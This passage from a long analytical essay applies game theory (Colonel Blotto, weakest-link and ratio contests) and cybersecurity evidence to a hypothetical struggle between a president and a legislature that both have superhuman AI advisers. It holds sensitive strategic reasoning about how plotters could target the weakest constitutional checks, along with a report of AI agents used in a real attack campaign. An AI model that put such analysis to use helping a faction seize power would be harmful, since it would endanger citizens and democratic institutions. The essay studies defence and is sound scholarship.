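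However, imitation explains only a small part of the trend. If strong sides had always won 76% of matched wars and 37% of the others, the growing share of unmatched wars would have lowered their overall share of victories by 6 or 7 percentage points, but it fell by 39. In the article's list, strong sides won more than nine in ten of the matched wars that began before 1850, but only about six in ten of those that began in 1950 or later. Something else made weak sides harder to beat, even when they fought in the way that should have suited their opponents.

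### Problems with the coding

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so in some of the weak side's wins it only survived. Counting survival as a win may be right for a legislature trying to keep its existing powers, but not for a movement trying to overthrow a government.

His definition of barbarism also depends partly on failure. He applied it to a bombing campaign if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. A failed bombing campaign is therefore more likely than a successful one to count as barbarism, and so as an indirect approach. If the defence is conventional, the two sides' approaches then differ, and under his theory strong sides should lose such wars.

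Hartigan (2009), in *Why the Weak Win Wars*, a master's thesis by a US Air Force major, pointed out that attacks on an enemy's ability to fight usually weaken its will too, and vice versa. He would classify concentration camps as direct attack if they were meant to take people out of the fight, whereas Arreguín-Toft classified them as barbarism. Hartigan also objected that the analysis treats each phase of a war as independent, although an early defeat can leave a side unable to recover, whatever it does later.

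Some entries are doubtful as well. A footnote in the article puts the Vietnam War among the wars with differing approaches, but the list puts it among the matched ones. Moving it changes the win rates by less than two percentage points, but the smaller group has only 22 wars, so a few debatable classifications could matter.

Arreguín-Toft's study doesn't measure planning skill, which is the main difficulty in using it to judge cleverness. A group without tanks or aircraft may turn to guerrilla warfare because it has no other choice. In a discussion on Small Wars Journal, Arreguín-Toft complained that military people tend to use "asymmetric" as a substitute for "clever" or "cunning". Part of what looks like an underdog's cleverness comes from having less to defend and fewer habits to unlearn, and giving its opponent a good adviser would not remove those advantages.

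### Errors, or something advice cannot fix

If strong sides lost through misjudgement, a superhuman adviser would have saved many of them. Some losses look like misjudgement. Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) argued that strong states tend to underestimate the cost of victory when the result depends more on each side's resolve than on its military strength. According to the University of Georgia's *power play*, she analysed 122 conflicts since the Second World War in which a major power fought a weaker opponent, and her statistical model got 80% of the results right. It gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the 1991 Gulf War. She seems to have tested the model on the same conflicts she used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new cases.

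A Soviet leader who had believed the 7% figure might not have invaded. Better advice for the strong side would then have prevented a war that the weak side won at terrible cost. In the imaginary country, a president whose adviser predicts that closing the opposition's newspapers will fail may leave them open. The opposition loses a chance to win but is probably better off.

In other failures, somebody in the government had the right answer. American leaders began bombing North Vietnam in 1965 to make it stop supporting the war in the South. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's reports indicated that destroying the targets had no military value, yet the bombing continued until a week before the presidential election of November 1968. The US Marines found a method of protecting villages that worked militarily and stayed within the laws of war, but it needed far more time than the American public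 had been led to expect. An adviser could have told the government to prepare the public for a long war, but could not have made the war short.

Another explanation is that strong states have less at stake. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a strong state's survival is rarely in danger in a small war, while the weak side has everything to lose, so the strong state's public or elites tire first. Arreguín-Toft replied that strong states often care deeply about distant wars, as Britain did in South Africa, and that Mack's theory can't explain why weak sides began to win more often. He accepted that impatience at home had driven the United States out of Vietnam, but argued that this impatience arose only because the war had lasted much longer than expected. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine similarly blames the failure of many Western campaigns against insurgents on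 sensitivity to casualties and reluctance to commit for long.

Organisations can also be slow to change. Hartigan asked why strong armies, which in theory can choose any strategy, so often choose one that doesn't give them the best chance of winning. He thought a poor choice could be rational at the start of a war, when a side doesn't yet know how its opponent will fight, but not later. In longer wars, he mainly blamed what he called institutional predisposition, which in the American case was a strong preference for direct attack. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, traced part of the problem to equipment. After the First World War, armies relied more and more on vehicles, and mechanised forces collect less information from the people around them. Even an excellent adviser to such an army would have poor information.

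MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argued that governments win fewer wars against insurgents because the political context has changed. He rejected explanations based on either the armies or the insurgents, and argued that the wars themselves had not changed much. If he is right, neither side's cleverness explains the trend, and giving both sides equally good advisers would do little to reverse it.

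Even when the strong side knows how to win, winning may not be worth it. Arreguín-Toft's own theory implies that barbarism defeats guerrillas, but he thought it undermined the peace that followed. The French army used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957. When the public found out, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, and France gave up its claims there within a few years. A strong side with a good adviser would often have to leave the weak side's approach unanswered, because countering it would do the strong side more harm than losing.

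### Whether AI help narrows skill gaps

Equalising skill matters only if AI brings people to the same level, and most of the evidence for that comes from ordinary work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people with more and less formal education did a demanding task with or without AI. The less educated, who had done worse without AI, gained more from it, and the paper describes these larger gains as the usual result in studies of AI at work.

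Participants who relied heavily on the AI did well even if they engaged little with the task. When participants later worked without it, only those who had combined heavy use with real engagement did much better. A faction could therefore match its rival by following an adviser without learning how to plan, and would fall behind again if it lost access. A government that could cut off the opposition's AI just before a crisis would gain more from doing so if the opposition had stopped thinking for itself.

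*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an AI assistant helped customer-service workers diagnose customers' problems and suggested solutions. The weakest workers became faster and gave better service, while the best workers saved little or no time overall and gave significantly worse service, so the gap between them narrowed. A superhuman adviser would be less likely to make good planners worse, since its suggestions would be better than their own.

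Neither experiment had assisted people compete against each other, so neither shows how often the weaker person would win. Go provides some evidence that the gap also narrows in competition, since superhuman programs helped weaker professionals slightly more than stronger ones. But factions may still plan unequally well if they differ in how well they question an adviser or how much computing power they can buy.

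### Opposition parties, dissidents and junior officers

Many of the strong sides in these wars were foreign powers that could go home. A ruler facing domestic opponents usually can't, and may lose office, wealth or freedom by giving in. The weaker side in a domestic power struggle therefore can't count on its opponent losing interest, so planning and resources matter more.

An opposition party usually has less money and fewer experts than the government. If it is also the weaker planner, an adviser as good as the government's should help it by drafting bills, finding errors in the budget and preparing lawsuits that it could not otherwise afford. Equal advice is more of a threat to an opposition party that has survived by campaigning better than a richer ruling party, because the ruling party's campaigns would become just as good and it would still have more money to spend on them.

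Dissidents would lose less if the state matched their general planning skill than if it matched their understanding of their own circles. They know which neighbours are trustworthy and which jokes people will understand but a censor will miss. An adviser can't supply that knowledge from public information. But a state that already collects private messages could use the same adviser to work out much of it, while the dissidents' adviser would have no comparable records of the security service. The state would then catch up in the one area where the dissidents had been ahead.

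Junior officers are at the opposite extreme, because they start with almost no planning staff while their generals have a large one. An adviser would give a captain something closer to a staff of his own. That could help captains plotting against a lawful government, and it could also help a captain judge whether a suspicious order from plotting generals was lawful. In both cases the generals would still command more units, so better planning would raise the captains' chances only as far as their numbers and luck allowed.

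## Contests on many fronts: one breach against a full defence

So far, each side has had one strength and used it in one contest. A real president has to divide money, lawyers and loyal officials among the courts, the budget, the regional governments and the army. The legislature has to do the same without knowing where the president will concentrate. The effect of equal advice depends on how many fronts there are and how many each side needs to win.

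### The Colonel Blotto game

The mathematician Émile Borel described this problem in 1921. In his game, two sides with fixed budgets divide them among several fronts without seeing each other's choices. Whoever puts more on a front wins it, and each side wants to win as many fronts as possible.

Neither side can safely settle on one plan. Suppose there are three fronts and each side has 6 units. If the president expects the legislature to put 2 on each front, the president can put 3 on the first, 3 on the second and none on the third, and win two of the three. If the legislature expects that plan, it can respond with 0, 4 and 2 and win two itself. When the budgets are equal, either side can beat any fixed plan by abandoning the front where the opponent is strongest and moving those units to the other two. Both sides therefore have to choose at random among many plans, as the president and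 the legislature did when choosing between the courts and the budget.

Working out how to randomise took most of a century. Borel and Ville solved the case of three fronts and equal budgets in 1938, according to *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025). In a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner solved the game for two fronts and unequal budgets. The memorandum also made the name Colonel Blotto standard. The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for three or more equally valuable fronts in 2006. In *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, he first worked out how the amount on each front should vary, and then how to combine those amounts into complete plans that never exceed the budget. With three fronts and 6 units per side, every amount from 0 to 4 should be equally likely on each front.

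Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, gave the first efficient method for finding nearly optimal strategies for any budgets and front values, and used ChatGPT to help make it faster. Two factions with good advisers could therefore both play nearly optimally, provided they knew each other's budgets and agreed on what each front was worth.

### What a weaker side can still win

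A simpler version, the General Lotto game, requires each side to stay within its budget only on average, so it can spend more on one occasion and less on another. If the weaker side has budget X and the stronger side has budget Y, perfect play gives the weaker side this share of the total value:

X / (2Y)

With budgets of 5 and 10, the weaker side wins 25% of the fronts on average. It does this by abandoning half the fronts, chosen at random, and matching the stronger side on the rest, where it wins half the time. Better planning cannot raise this share, because the stronger side makes every amount between zero and twice its average equally likely on each front. Each extra unit the weaker side spends therefore adds the same amount to its chance of winning a front, whichever front it goes to.

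Doubling both budgets leaves the weaker side's share at 25%. Advice that multiplies both sides' capabilities equally therefore cancels out, as in the ratio formula. The weaker side still wins something even when neither side makes mistakes, but only because it can keep its opponent from predicting what it will do.

That guarantee depends on a flexible budget. Dziubiński notes that when budgets are fixed, a stronger side can sometimes defend every front. With 100 units and ten fronts, it can put 10 on each, so a side with 9 units never wins any, although the General Lotto formula gives it 4.5%. Paarporn and Marden (2026) report in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey for control engineers, that the fixed-budget and flexible-budget games give identical results for equally valuable fronts if the weaker side has at least 2/n of the stronger side's budget, where n is the number of fronts.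 With ten fronts, that is a fifth.

The share of fronts a faction wins can differ from its chance of taking power. A party that wins a quarter of the regional governments controls that quarter, but if plotters need only one success to take over, winning a quarter of the fronts is far more than enough.

### When one breach is enough

A defender who must hold every point has a weakest-link objective, and an attacker who needs only one has a best-shot objective. Paarporn and Marden give the result for this case, again with budgets that hold on average. Let X now be the defender's budget, Y the attacker's and n the number of vulnerabilities. Under perfect play, the defender's chance of holding everything is

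1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY, and X/(2nY) otherwise.

This is the chance the defender would have on a single front against an attacker with n times the budget. The table gives the defender's chance with starting budgets of 10 against 1, and after equal advice has improved both sides in each of two ways.

| Vulnerabilities | Budgets 10 and 1 | Both double (20 and 2) | Both gain 1 (11 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
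| 5 | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 14% |

A defender with a budget of 10 and five vulnerabilities has a 75% chance of preventing a breach by an attacker with a budget of 1. Doubling both budgets leaves that chance unchanged, but doubling the number of vulnerabilities cuts it to 50%, and doubling the number again cuts it to 25%. To keep a 75% chance, the defender needs a budget of 20 with ten vulnerabilities and 40 with twenty. A 99% chance takes a budget of 250 even with only five. Adding the same amount to both budgets hurts the defender, because one extra unit doubles the attacker's budget but raises the defender's by only a tenth.

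The strategies show why the attacker has such an advantage. With five vulnerabilities and a budget of 10, the defender picks a random level of protection between 0 and 4 and applies it to all five. The attacker puts everything on one randomly chosen vulnerability. Attacking a second would gain nothing, because both have the same protection and the larger attack succeeds whenever the smaller one would. Each one-unit increase in protection therefore uses five units of the defender's budget, while the attacker can match it with one.

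The 25% risk in this example also depends on the attacker being free to choose when to strike. An attacker with an average budget of 1 unit does nothing half the time, and otherwise attacks with up to 4 units. If the attacker could never use more than 1 unit, the defender could put 2 units on every vulnerability and be safe. Plotters can often save up money and favours and wait for a good moment, so the 25% figure may be closer to the truth for them.

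The flexible budget can also lead to strange recommendations for the defender. With twenty vulnerabilities, the best strategy leaves all of them unprotected half the time to allow strong protection the other half. That makes sense for a company protecting a website against repeated attacks, because it can recover from a breach, but a legislature that leaves itself unprotected for a year may not survive.

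### When defenders give up

In the weakest-link theorem, unspent resources have no other use. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, instead studied sides that choose how much to spend and lose whatever they spend, with each front following the ratio formula with r = 1. They found that defenders facing many fronts sometimes surrender without a fight. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta later proved that Clark and Konrad's equilibrium is the only one.

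Their formulas give these results if holding every front is worth 200 to the defender and breaking through one is worth 80 to the attacker.

| Fronts | Defender puts up a fight | Defender holds every front | Defender's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 71% | 102 |
| 2 | always | 51% | 44 |
| 3 | always | 36% | 10 |
| 4 | 83% of the time | 26% | 0 |
| 10 | 28% of the time | 10% | 0 |

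With three fronts, defending them is barely worthwhile. With four, a defender who always fought would lose on average, so the defender sometimes gives up at the start. This happens when the number of fronts minus one, multiplied by the attacker's prize, exceeds the defender's prize. Clark and Konrad found that an advantage for the defender on every front only delays this, since the defender's expected gain still falls to zero with enough fronts.

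The legislature's adviser might therefore correctly tell legislators that they would lose more than they would gain by resisting a president who can attack them in ten places. As with surrender under the difference formula, this calculation leaves out the public's losses. An adviser instructed to count those losses would recommend fighting in many more cases.

If the larger allocation always wins, as in the Colonel Blotto game, attackers concentrate on a single target. Under the ratio formula they attack every front, because the outcome on each front is independent and several small attempts give them several chances. Suppose a defender puts 16 units on each of four fronts and the attacker has 13 in total. Putting all 13 on one front gives the attacker a 45% chance of a breach, while spreading them evenly gives a 52% chance.

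### What people did in the laboratory

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both predictions on 96 students, who took turns as attacker and defender of four targets. Holding all four was worth 200 tokens to the defender, and breaking through one was worth 40 or 80 to the attacker. Some rounds used the auction rule, under which the larger allocation always won a target, and others used the lottery rule, which is the ratio formula with r = 1.

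The abstract of an earlier version, *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, reports that attackers struck a single target more than 80% of the time under the auction rule, as predicted. They did so almost 45% of the time under the lottery rule, although in theory they should always attack all four. The 2018 version, which also counts rounds with no attack, reports that attackers attacked at most one target in 81% to 89% of cases under the auction rule and 51% to 54% under the lottery rule, where they attacked all four only 24% to 32% of the time.

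Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally focus on the one success they need. This seemed to lower their earnings. Under the lottery rule, with a prize of 40 tokens, attackers who hit one target earned 3.8 tokens on average and those who hit all four earned 6.7, leaving out attackers who spent wildly. The difference nearly disappears when the wild spenders are included. A superhuman adviser would tell attackers to spread their efforts wherever luck plays a large part, so defenders may owe some of their present safety to a human habit that good advice would remove.

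Defenders were closer to the theory. When the attacker's prize was larger, the theory predicted that defenders would protect nothing 17% of the time under the lottery rule and 37.5% under the auction rule. They did so 12% and 30% of the time.

People were more stubborn when attacks came one after another. *Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) had 96 students play a siege in which the attacker needed to win one battle and the defender had to win them all. Whoever spent more won each battle, and both sides saw the result before the next one. In theory, a defender should give up at once if victory is worth too little to justify fighting all the battles ahead, because a win now only leads to more battles that are not worth fighting.

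With three battles and prizes of 150 for the defender and 50 for the attacker, theory predicted that defenders would hold out 31% of the time, and they did so 41% of the time. When the defender's prize was only 100, the prediction was 0% and the actual figure was 29%. Both sides spent more than was optimal in theory, so this resistance was expensive. But defenders with the smaller prize would have lost every siege if they had followed perfect advice on maximizing their earnings. The students were playing for a few dollars and may have enjoyed winning for its own sake. Legislators may also resist for reasons other than expected gain, and an adviser that talked them out of it would help the president.

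### Making the attacker win everywhere

An attacker who has to win at every point has the same disadvantage as a weakest-link defender. A defender can create this situation through redundancy, which means having several copies of something when one is enough. If the defender's budget is 10 and the attacker's is 1, a defence of five points fails 25% of the time if all five must hold and 1% of the time if any one is enough. Even with a budget of 1 against 10, a defender who needs only one of twenty copies to survive succeeds 75% of the time.

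Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, modelled networks that combine both kinds of structure, using the auction rule. A group of n targets that must all hold adds n to the defender's exposure, and a group in which one survivor is enough adds only 1/n. Suppose a government has five essential offices, holding them all is worth 200 to the defender, and breaking one is worth 80 to the attacker. The exposure is 5, and the defender's expected gain is zero. If each office has three interchangeable versions, the exposure falls to about 1.7 and the expected gain rises to about 67.

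The defender in this model never guards more than one copy in each group, but the attacker does not know which one and has to attack them all. The protection from redundancy therefore depends partly on secrecy. An attacker whose adviser could work out which copy was guarded would meet resistance only there, and could plan for it. The copies must also be able to fail separately, since three courts whose judges all owe their careers to the president give little more protection than one.

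Many systems have several paths, each with several points where it can be broken. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who needs one intact path through a network, for example to deliver a message. The attacker has to break at least one point on every path. With equal budgets and one path of four points, the weakest-link formula gives the defender a 12.5% chance of success. The same reasoning gives 37.5% for three separate paths of four points each. The defender's best plan is to protect one path chosen at random, while the attacker has to spread the same budget over three points, one on each path.

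Connections can help a defender even when both ends of each one need protection. Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023), in *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, studied a defender who keeps a link between two points only by holding both. If six offices communicate through one central office, each side has 6 units, both use fixed plans and the attacker wins ties, the attacker can cut every link by putting all 6 units on the centre. If both sides randomise and can vary how many units they use in total, the defender saves a quarter of the links on average. The defender also saves a quarter in a chain of offices or a ring with an even number of them. Networks with more connections appear to be easier to defend.

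Under the majority objective, a side has to win more than half of the fronts, a requirement between needing every front and needing only one. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, give the American Electoral College as an example, since each candidate needs any combination of states that adds up to a majority. This rule gives neither side a built-in advantage. The majority objective is the hardest to analyse, and Paarporn and Marden report exact strategies for only three fronts.

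The president's chance of getting emergency powers approved depends heavily on how many judges must agree. Suppose the president has a 30% chance of winning over each of nine judges, and the judges decide independently. The president then has a 96% chance of winning over at least one, a 10% chance of winning a majority and about one chance in 50,000 of winning all nine. A rule that let any single judge authorise emergency powers would be almost no check, while a rule that required all nine to agree would rarely let anything through, including measures that were needed.

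### Which checks have which structure

Constitutions mix all of these structures. The table sorts some common arrangements by what the plotters need to achieve.

| Arrangement | What plotters need | Who must win everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency laws, any one of which could let a president suspend the legislature | One usable loophole | Defenders |
| A constitutional change that needs two chambers, a court and the regions to approve it | All of them | Plotters |
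| Several separate ways to stop a decree, such as a lawsuit or a budget vote | One broken step on every route | Plotters, across the routes |
| A court or legislature that decides by majority | More than half the votes | Neither |
| Removal of a president by one chamber's accusation and another's conviction | One friendly chamber | Defenders |

The last arrangement is a check on the president, yet it puts the president's opponents on the weakest-link side, because they have to win in both chambers and then officials have to obey the result. Requiring several bodies to agree protects whatever is already in place, so it helps the legislature while the president is still asking for new powers, but helps the president once the legislature is trying to take back powers the president has already taken.

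The same body can also be redundant against one threat and a weak link against another. Capturing the constitutional court gains plotters little if it is one of four bodies that must approve an amendment, but may be enough if the court alone can declare an election invalid. An attacker who can see how well each body protects itself will choose the weakest, which matters when the bodies have separate budgets. Better advisers may also open new fronts by finding loopholes that nobody had noticed.

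Suppose an emergency decree in the imaginary country lasts until the legislature, the court and the officials who carry out the court's rulings have all acted against it. The president then needs to win over only one of the three, even if both sides have identical advisers. If the decree lapses after thirty days unless the legislature and the court both renew it, the president has to win over both. The legislature can then stop the decree by doing nothing, which takes much less money and courage than reversing it.

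## Finding and closing vulnerabilities when both sides search better

The weakest-link theorem takes the vulnerabilities as given. In practice someone has to find them first, and superhuman advisers would make both sides better at it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that equal increases in both sides' investment tend to help the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

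Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a country building a wall along its border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so the second half is worth far more to the defender than the first. France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications on its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

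### Ten vulnerabilities

Suppose the imaginary country has ten vulnerabilities. The president's adviser and the legislature's adviser each find any given one with probability q, independently of each other, and the legislature closes everything it finds. The president can use a vulnerability only if the president's adviser found it and the legislature's adviser missed it, which happens with probability q(1 − q). The president's chance of holding at least one is

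1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

This comes to 61% at q = 0.1, 94% at q = 0.5, 61% at q = 0.9 and 9.5% at q = 0.99. When both advisers search badly, they rarely find the same vulnerabilities, so most of what the president's adviser finds is still open. When both find nearly everything, the president knows of almost nothing that the legislature doesn't. The legislature is worse off if both advisers improve from 0.1 to 0.5, but much better off if both improve from 0.5 to 0.99.

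Garfinkel and Dafoe model the number of vulnerabilities that only the attacker has found. If there are ten in total and both sides put in equal effort, this number averages 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten.

The more vulnerabilities there are, the better the search has to be. With 100 vulnerabilities, the president's chance at q = 0.99 is 63%, and both advisers would have to reach 0.999 to bring it back down to 9.5%. If no adviser could ever find more than 90% of vulnerabilities, the president's chance would stop falling at 61%, even with only ten vulnerabilities.

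The pattern does not hold in every conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that it follows if full protection at a point defeats any attack there, the defender can eventually protect every point fully, the attacker can exploit gaps until then, and the whole attack fails if it fails at every point. A warship under missile attack probably can't meet the second condition, because its interceptors get in each other's way when it fires too many. Adding missiles on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

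### Finding more than you can close

The legislature may not close every vulnerability it finds. If it closes a share s of those it finds, the president can use each vulnerability with probability q(1 − sq). The table gives the probability that the president can use at least one of the ten.

| Chance of finding each one (q) | Legislature closes all its finds | Closes 80% | Closes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
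| 0.1 | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 90% | 99.9% |

Suppose each side has a 99% chance of finding any given vulnerability (q = 0.99). If the legislature closes 80% of the vulnerabilities it finds, the president still has a 90% chance of finding one that is open. Searching perfectly would lower this only to 89%, whereas closing 99% of the vulnerabilities it finds would lower it to 18%. If the legislature closes half or fewer, better search on both sides never helps it.

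Even if both sides used the same adviser, the president could still exploit vulnerabilities that the legislature found but didn't close. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders gain when the two sides tend to find the same vulnerabilities. If both sides got identical lists, the president would never hold a vulnerability that the legislature had missed. But if the legislature closed only 80% of its list, the president would still have an 89% chance of holding at least one open vulnerability at q = 0.99.

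Defenders have more hope if they can search and repair repeatedly. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved that defenders eventually close every weakness in a fixed, finite set if the chance of finding each open weakness in a round never falls below some positive minimum, repairs work, and later changes do not undo earlier repairs. The paper is about protecting AI systems from malicious inputs, but this theorem applies more widely. With ten weaknesses and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, the defenders can be at least 95% sure of having closed them all after 51 rounds. If new weaknesses keep appearing, the defenders may eventually close each one but always have some open.

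### Who is faster

Speed also matters because the president can use a loophole on the day both advisers find it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a stream of new software flaws. Each flaw draws a growing crowd of attackers until the defender finds it and reaches it in a queue of repairs. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the crowd's growth rate is lower than both the rate at which the defender finds flaws and the defender's spare repair capacity (the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear).

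In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, the defender finds flaws at a rate of 0.25 and has spare repair capacity of 0.20, and each flaw is attacked 34 times on average. They then doubled the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, and the rates at which the defender finds and repairs flaws. Spare repair capacity rose to 1.20, but the crowd's growth rate rose to 0.55, above the finding rate of 0.50, so the average number of attacks became infinite. Most flaws would still be attacked only a few times, but a few that stayed open for a very long time would be attacked an enormous number of times.

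The crowd's growth more than tripled because attackers attracted others at twice the old rate but still finished and left at the old rate. If every rate in the model had doubled, the average would have stayed at 34, because the same events would have happened twice as fast. Equal advice is unlikely to speed up every part of a political struggle equally, since legislatures would still have to meet and vote.

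Finding was the slower step in that example, but in real software the slower step now seems to be repair.

### AI search in real software

Cybersecurity is the field where researchers can best measure AI search by both sides. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, compares published evidence of what AI systems can do with a decade of public records of software flaws. By October 2025, AI agents had found, confirmed and fixed flaws in real software without human help. Models that anyone can download reached a similar level at finding and confirming flaws about ten months after the first system did.

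The main public catalogue of software flaws then gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. In the software whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records credit an AI system, but most name no tool, so nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused.

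The number of new records was still rising in October 2026, so defenders do not seem close to finding every flaw, and it is uncertain whether they ever will. Lbath and colleagues cite one older study that found no clear sign of flaws running out in mature software, and another that found flaws declining in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

Repair has not become noticeably faster. The Zero Day Initiative passes reports of flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of its cases, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Some owners of code have done much better, and three vendors that searched their own software shipped many times more fixes than before. But outside maintainers fixed the flaws in only 5% to 26% of the reports that large search programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58%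 to 94% for programmes that selected their reports carefully. The rates for bulk reports were already low before AI systems joined the search. The programmes also differ in other ways, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap.

Fixes also fail sometimes. In an earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

The records do not show attackers pulling ahead either. The US cybersecurity agency typically lists a flaw as under attack 2 to 5 days after the flaw's public record appears, and this has not changed since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled more findings as quickly as before, or that attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale. Some attackers certainly use AI. Cosandal and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently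 disclosed flaws in PaperCut's software and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

AI may also be leading different searchers to the same flaws. Before AI search, outsiders rediscovered only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year, by one estimate. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as if it were already public. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, overlapping finds should help defenders, but only if the defenders repair the flaw before someone else uses it.

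Giving defenders the better search tool first gives them some time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers have a similar tool. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months later. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Four months is barely longer than the usual time from report to fix in the Zero Day Initiative's cases. A legislature that got a better adviser four months before the president would benefit only if it could change the law in that time.

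### Known flaws that stay open

A software fix protects only those who install it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon on flaws that attackers were already known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. According to the security firm Qualys, which contributed to Verizon's report, the workload from such flaws grew by 78%. Security teams closed the cases they got to as quickly as before, but they got to a smaller share of all cases.

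Sistany, an independent researcher, argues that teams fix the easiest flaws first, so a disproportionate share of those left open are faults in the basic design, which are hard to change and often useful to an attacker. He accepts that there are exceptions and has not measured the effect. He also points out that an organisation's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws is itself worth stealing, because it saves the attacker the search.

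Other work also emphasizes repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulated networks of connected systems in which the people sorting reports did worse as the queue grew. Finding flaws faster was not enough to protect the networks, which held up better when repair was quick and the systems depended less on one another. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that known, unpatched flaws remain central to attacks on companies, and suggests that AI may help defenders most by speeding up repair.

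Some organisations lag far behind the average. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software with few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Many such organisations have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each attack cheaper.

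Defensive AI protects an organisation only if the organisation acts on what the AI finds. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) argues that both attack and defence get easier as an organisation becomes more skilled at managing complex technology. A provincial election office might have survived for decades with weak procedures because nobody capable had studied them. Once the president's AI adviser can study every such office in an afternoon, the office needs staff who can change its procedures quickly, and a better adviser of its own cannot provide them.

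### How a constitution differs from software

Even for software, nobody has shown that AI favours attackers or defenders overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn concludes that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. Applying these arguments to politics adds more uncertainty, because some differences between constitutions and software help attackers and others help defenders.

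Some differences between law and software help defenders. A constitution and its main laws are far shorter than an operating system, so a superhuman adviser might find almost every gap in them. An amendment takes effect across the whole country at once, whereas a software fix protects only the users who install it. Judges and officers can also refuse to go along with a president who exploits a loophole, whereas a computer does whatever a flaw allows.

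Legal gaps are harder to close than software flaws. A software company can change its own code, but closing a legal gap takes a legislative majority, and changing a constitution often takes more. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that defending against harmful uses of AI often requires more cooperation than attacking does.

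The need for agreement also affects which gaps stay open. Legislators will readily close gaps that nobody plans to use, but the president's allies will block repairs to the ones the president wants. Suppose the legislature closes eight of ten gaps, leaving open the emergency-law loophole and a power to dismiss the election commission. If each gap instead had an independent 80% chance of being repaired, the president's chance of success at q = 0.99 would be about 90%. With those two gaps certain to stay open, it is over 99.9%.

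Debating a repair also reveals the gap to everyone. Lbath and colleagues describe demonstrations in which AI systems turned published software fixes into working attacks within hours. An open debate would harm the legislature less if the president's adviser had already found the gap, as it usually would have if both sides searched equally well.

Some vulnerabilities are people, such as a general with large debts or a judge who badly wants a promotion. Lohn points out that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have access. The legislature might press to have the general moved, but the successor may have a different weakness. Acting on an adviser's suspicions could also make loyal officers resentful. Majumdar and Chavan's theorem requires a fixed set of vulnerabilities for complete repair, but people's debts, ambitions and friendships keep changing.

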